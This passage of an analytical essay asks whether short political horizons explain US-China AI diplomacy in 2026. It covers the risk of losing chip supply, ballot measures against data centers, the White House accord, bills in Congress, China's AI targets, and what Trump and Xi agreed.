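The chance that a government will break a promise reduces its value to a partner in the same way that exit risk reduces the value of a distant payoff to a leader. Suppose a Chinese company can use American chips that are worth 10 a year to it or Chinese ones that are worth 6. If it chooses American chips and later loses access, it gets nothing from then on. With a discount rate of r and a yearly risk h of losing access, the American chips are worth 10/(r + h) and the Chinese chips are worth 6/r. The company should choose the American ones only if

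h < 2r/3.

A company with a discount rate of 25 percent would accept a yearly risk of almost 17 percent that its supplier cuts it off. At 10 percent it would accept less than 7 percent, and at 3 percent only 2 percent. A patient company needs a more reliable supplier because it gives more weight to the years after a cutoff. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found a similar pattern among American trade policy-makers.

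In practice, a company can buy American chips while Chinese ones improve, so losing access would not leave it with nothing. Chinese companies have done some of this, but Bessent said in November that they had placed few orders for the H200 while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that neither side discussed chip controls at the leaders' summit in May, partly because Beijing no longer saw lifting them as very urgent. Each reversal has probably made American chips less useful for bargaining.

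An agreement to share the gains from AI would have to last much longer than a chip license. To last until 2043, it would have to survive four presidential elections. If it had a 75 percent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all four would be 32 percent. At 90 percent each, its chance would be about two in three. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to abandon than an executive order, but presidents have abandoned treaties too. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

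American policy has been steadier on keeping the most advanced chips out of China, an aim that has lasted more than four years under two presidents who agree on little else. A promise to withhold something from a rival may be easier to keep than a promise to share with one, because presidents look tougher when they withhold than when they share.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters also made decisions affecting AI in 2026. On November 3, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to the news outlet Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

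Data centers harm their neighbors right away, while most of the benefits from AI would come later and go to the whole country. Even a perfectly patient resident might have voted against a data center, so the votes don't necessarily show impatience. If a data center were worth $10 billion to the country but did $200 million of harm to a county of 50,000 people, the benefit would be about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. The harm would be $4,000 for each county resident, who would lose on the deal however long they waited for the benefit.

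Compensation might help. Paying every resident $5,000 would cost the developer $250 million, a small part of what the project is worth. Money would help less if residents did not trust the company to keep its other promises, or if they opposed AI itself.

The approaching election influenced diplomacy more directly. When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump urged him to produce more refined petroleum. High energy prices might have affected the vote, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

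### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, five weeks before the elections, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

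Trump could take credit for the accord before the vote, and the companies would do the work afterward. But short deadlines also make sense for a technology that changes every few months. The accord's main weakness is that it could easily end. Companies can withdraw from their voluntary commitments, and the president who takes office in January 2029, less than two years after the standards are due, could drop the accord without Congress's approval.

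A law would last longer but take effect later. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

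The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, when a new president would take office and decide how strictly to enforce it. AGI might already exist by then, according to Hassabis's forecast.

A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules. Still, members of the House would face voters in November 2028, after passing the law but before companies had to bear most of its costs. This timing makes it easier to vote for the law, but it also leaves members with nothing to show for it except the law itself. Preventing a disaster wins few votes in any case, as Healy and Malhotra found with flood protection.

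### China's targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035

China's leaders publish longer-term goals. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced its AI Plus policy in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. In March 2026, China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which also covers AI.

| Deadline | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications above 70% | AI Plus |
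| 2030 | Adoption above 90% | AI Plus |
| 2030 | Research spending to grow by more than 7% a year | Five-year plan |
| 2030 | Core digital industries to produce 12.5% of GDP | Five-year plan |
| 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" | AI Plus |

If research spending meets its target, it will be at least 40 percent higher in 2030 than in 2025. No American AI policy has comparable goals for 2035, and a president would have little power to enforce such goals after leaving office.

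These dates do not prove that China's leaders are patient. A target for 2035 is easy to announce, and the most precise AI Plus target was due only two years after the policy came out. The targets also concern how widely people use AI, not anything like Drexler's thousandfold expansion. They resemble goals for electricity or the internet, which made countries richer over decades.

### Officials who will soon be promoted

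Local officials carry out much of China's industrial policy, and their careers depend on superiors rather than voters. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, a 2005 study of provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that leaders whose provinces' economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. An official who wants promotion therefore has a reason to favor projects that raise growth quickly.

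Suppose a mayor discounts the future at 3 percent a year and has a 30 percent chance each year of moving to another job. She can build a computing center that brings 1 unit of benefit in two years, or fund training that brings 3 units in eight years. If she expected to stay, the training would be worth two and a half times as much to her as the computing center. With the risk of moving, it is worth less than half as much as the center, because a successor will probably get the credit.

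In *China's Local Political Budget Cycles* (2009), Gang Guo found that county government spending per person grew fastest in a leader's third and fourth years in office, when superiors were likely to be considering the next promotion. The counties had a political cycle much like the one Nordhaus described, even though they had no competitive elections.

Researchers disagree about how much growth matters for promotion. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied members of the party's Central Committee and found no evidence that strong growth earned them higher ranks. Connections to senior leaders, education and the ability to collect revenue mattered more. Central Committee members outrank most local officials, for whom growth may matter more. Officials who advance through connections could also have short horizons, since a patron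 may want results soon or may fall from power.

Some of the waste expected from these incentives has already appeared in AI. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese companies and local governments had rushed to build hundreds of AI data centers. Two Chinese news outlets estimated that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. That July, Xi complained that every province seemed to want the same few industries, including AI and computing power. But some of the capacity was idle because its builders misjudged what kind of computing developers would need, and private American investors have also built too much in past booms.

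Xi's time horizon is harder to judge. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. He is 73 and has named no successor, and the next party congress is due in 2027. *After Xi*, a 2021 report by Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette, warned that he had strengthened his authority at the expense of orderly transfers of power and had pushed China toward a possible succession crisis.

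If Xi had an 8 percent chance each year of leaving office through age, illness or politics, he would have about even odds of still being in power in 2035, but only a one in four chance in 2043. He can expect to see the results of a five-year plan while in office, which an American president in a second term cannot, but he can't count on seeing AI abundance unless it comes quickly. He may care a great deal about what the Communist Party inherits from him, but a disputed succession could undo his promises to other countries, as an American election could undo a president's.

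### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami for mid-December. Earlier efforts had achieved little. Biden's government held one round of official AI talks with China in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) called the previous dialogues failures but thought the circumstances had improved.

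| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether the talks will lead to any commitments |
| AI incidents | To set up a direct channel between the governments | What counts as an incident |
| Military AI | That humans should be involved in military decisions | How this will work in practice |
| Trade | To seek lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction | Final approval of the cuts |

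The dialogue and the incident channel came out of the Washington summit. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

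Trump and Xi reached the military agreement in Shenzhen, and Bessent is the main source for it. He said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The word "involved" is also loose enough to include an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets.

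The Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, but these steps may still be useful. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Frequent meetings may also help each side respond sooner if the other cheats, which makes cooperation easier for impatient players.

Official accounts of the September and November meetings contain no agreement to limit how fast AI advances or how capable it becomes, or to share its future gains. The closest is a remark by Trump, in Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, that lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation.

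### Why they did not agree to share the gains

Short horizons explain some of what the leaders agreed to. China will buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, Trump's last full year in office. In September, the two governments extended their tariff truce by only two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), and in November they left the decision on its future to the Miami meeting. If AGI arrives in 2029 and abundance follows on Binder's schedule, Trump will be 97 and Xi 90 when the tenth doubling is complete.

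Yet a leader with a short horizon should find it easy to promise to share wealth in 2043, because he would get the praise now and a successor would have to pay. Trump and Xi did not make even a vague promise of this kind, which suggests that they had some other objection or that the idea never occurred to them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objected to international control of AI in general. After the Washington summit, he said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Neither argued that the benefits of cooperation would come too late.

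Security fears explain the chip restrictions well. Bessent argued in November that American companies needed to stay ahead because a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government could believe this even if it valued future benefits as much as present ones. Security fears are also consistent with the one military measure the leaders accepted, because keeping a human involved does not require either side to give up any capability. Sharing the gains from AI could make a rival richer and therefore better armed.

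China's behavior also suggests that rivalry, more than impatience, keeps it from sharing the benefits of AI with the United States. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. Its leaders were evidently willing to share some benefits with countries that do not threaten them and might become useful allies. If impatience were the main obstacle, it should have discouraged these partnerships too, although even impatient leaders might want them because they may bring diplomatic benefits quickly.

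Each side also has reasons to doubt the other's word. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted tighter controls on Chinese AI whatever happened. Two months later, the United States announced its new chip restrictions on the day Trump set out to meet Xi. American officials, for their part, say that China has bought the soybeans it promised but has fallen behind on other farm goods and on deliveries of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

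More patience would not remove this distrust, because a more patient partner may demand a more reliable promise, as the example of the chip buyer shows. One expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the new stability depended on whether the Trump administration kept up its pragmatic approach, and for how long. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also reports that analysts see shifting politics in Washington as a threat to the truce.

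Doubt about the payoff may explain why nobody raised the subject of how to divide AI's gains. Trump has often dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and China has set targets for AI as a way to modernize an ordinary economy. Both governments clearly expect AI to be valuable. But if they expect it to add a percentage point or two to growth, trying to take most of the gains is still tempting, as in Drexler's example of a slightly larger pie. Officials who have never imagined a thousandfold expansion have no reason to negotiate over how to divide it.

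Fear and distrust therefore explain the missing agreement better than short horizons do, and doubt about abundance is at least as plausible an explanation. The leaders could test this by considering a project that pays off sooner, such as a joint program to use AI against cancer, with results shared within two years. If delay is the obstacle, the program should appeal to both leaders. If they refuse because it would help a rival or because they could not trust each other with the data, more time in office probably wouldn't change their minds.
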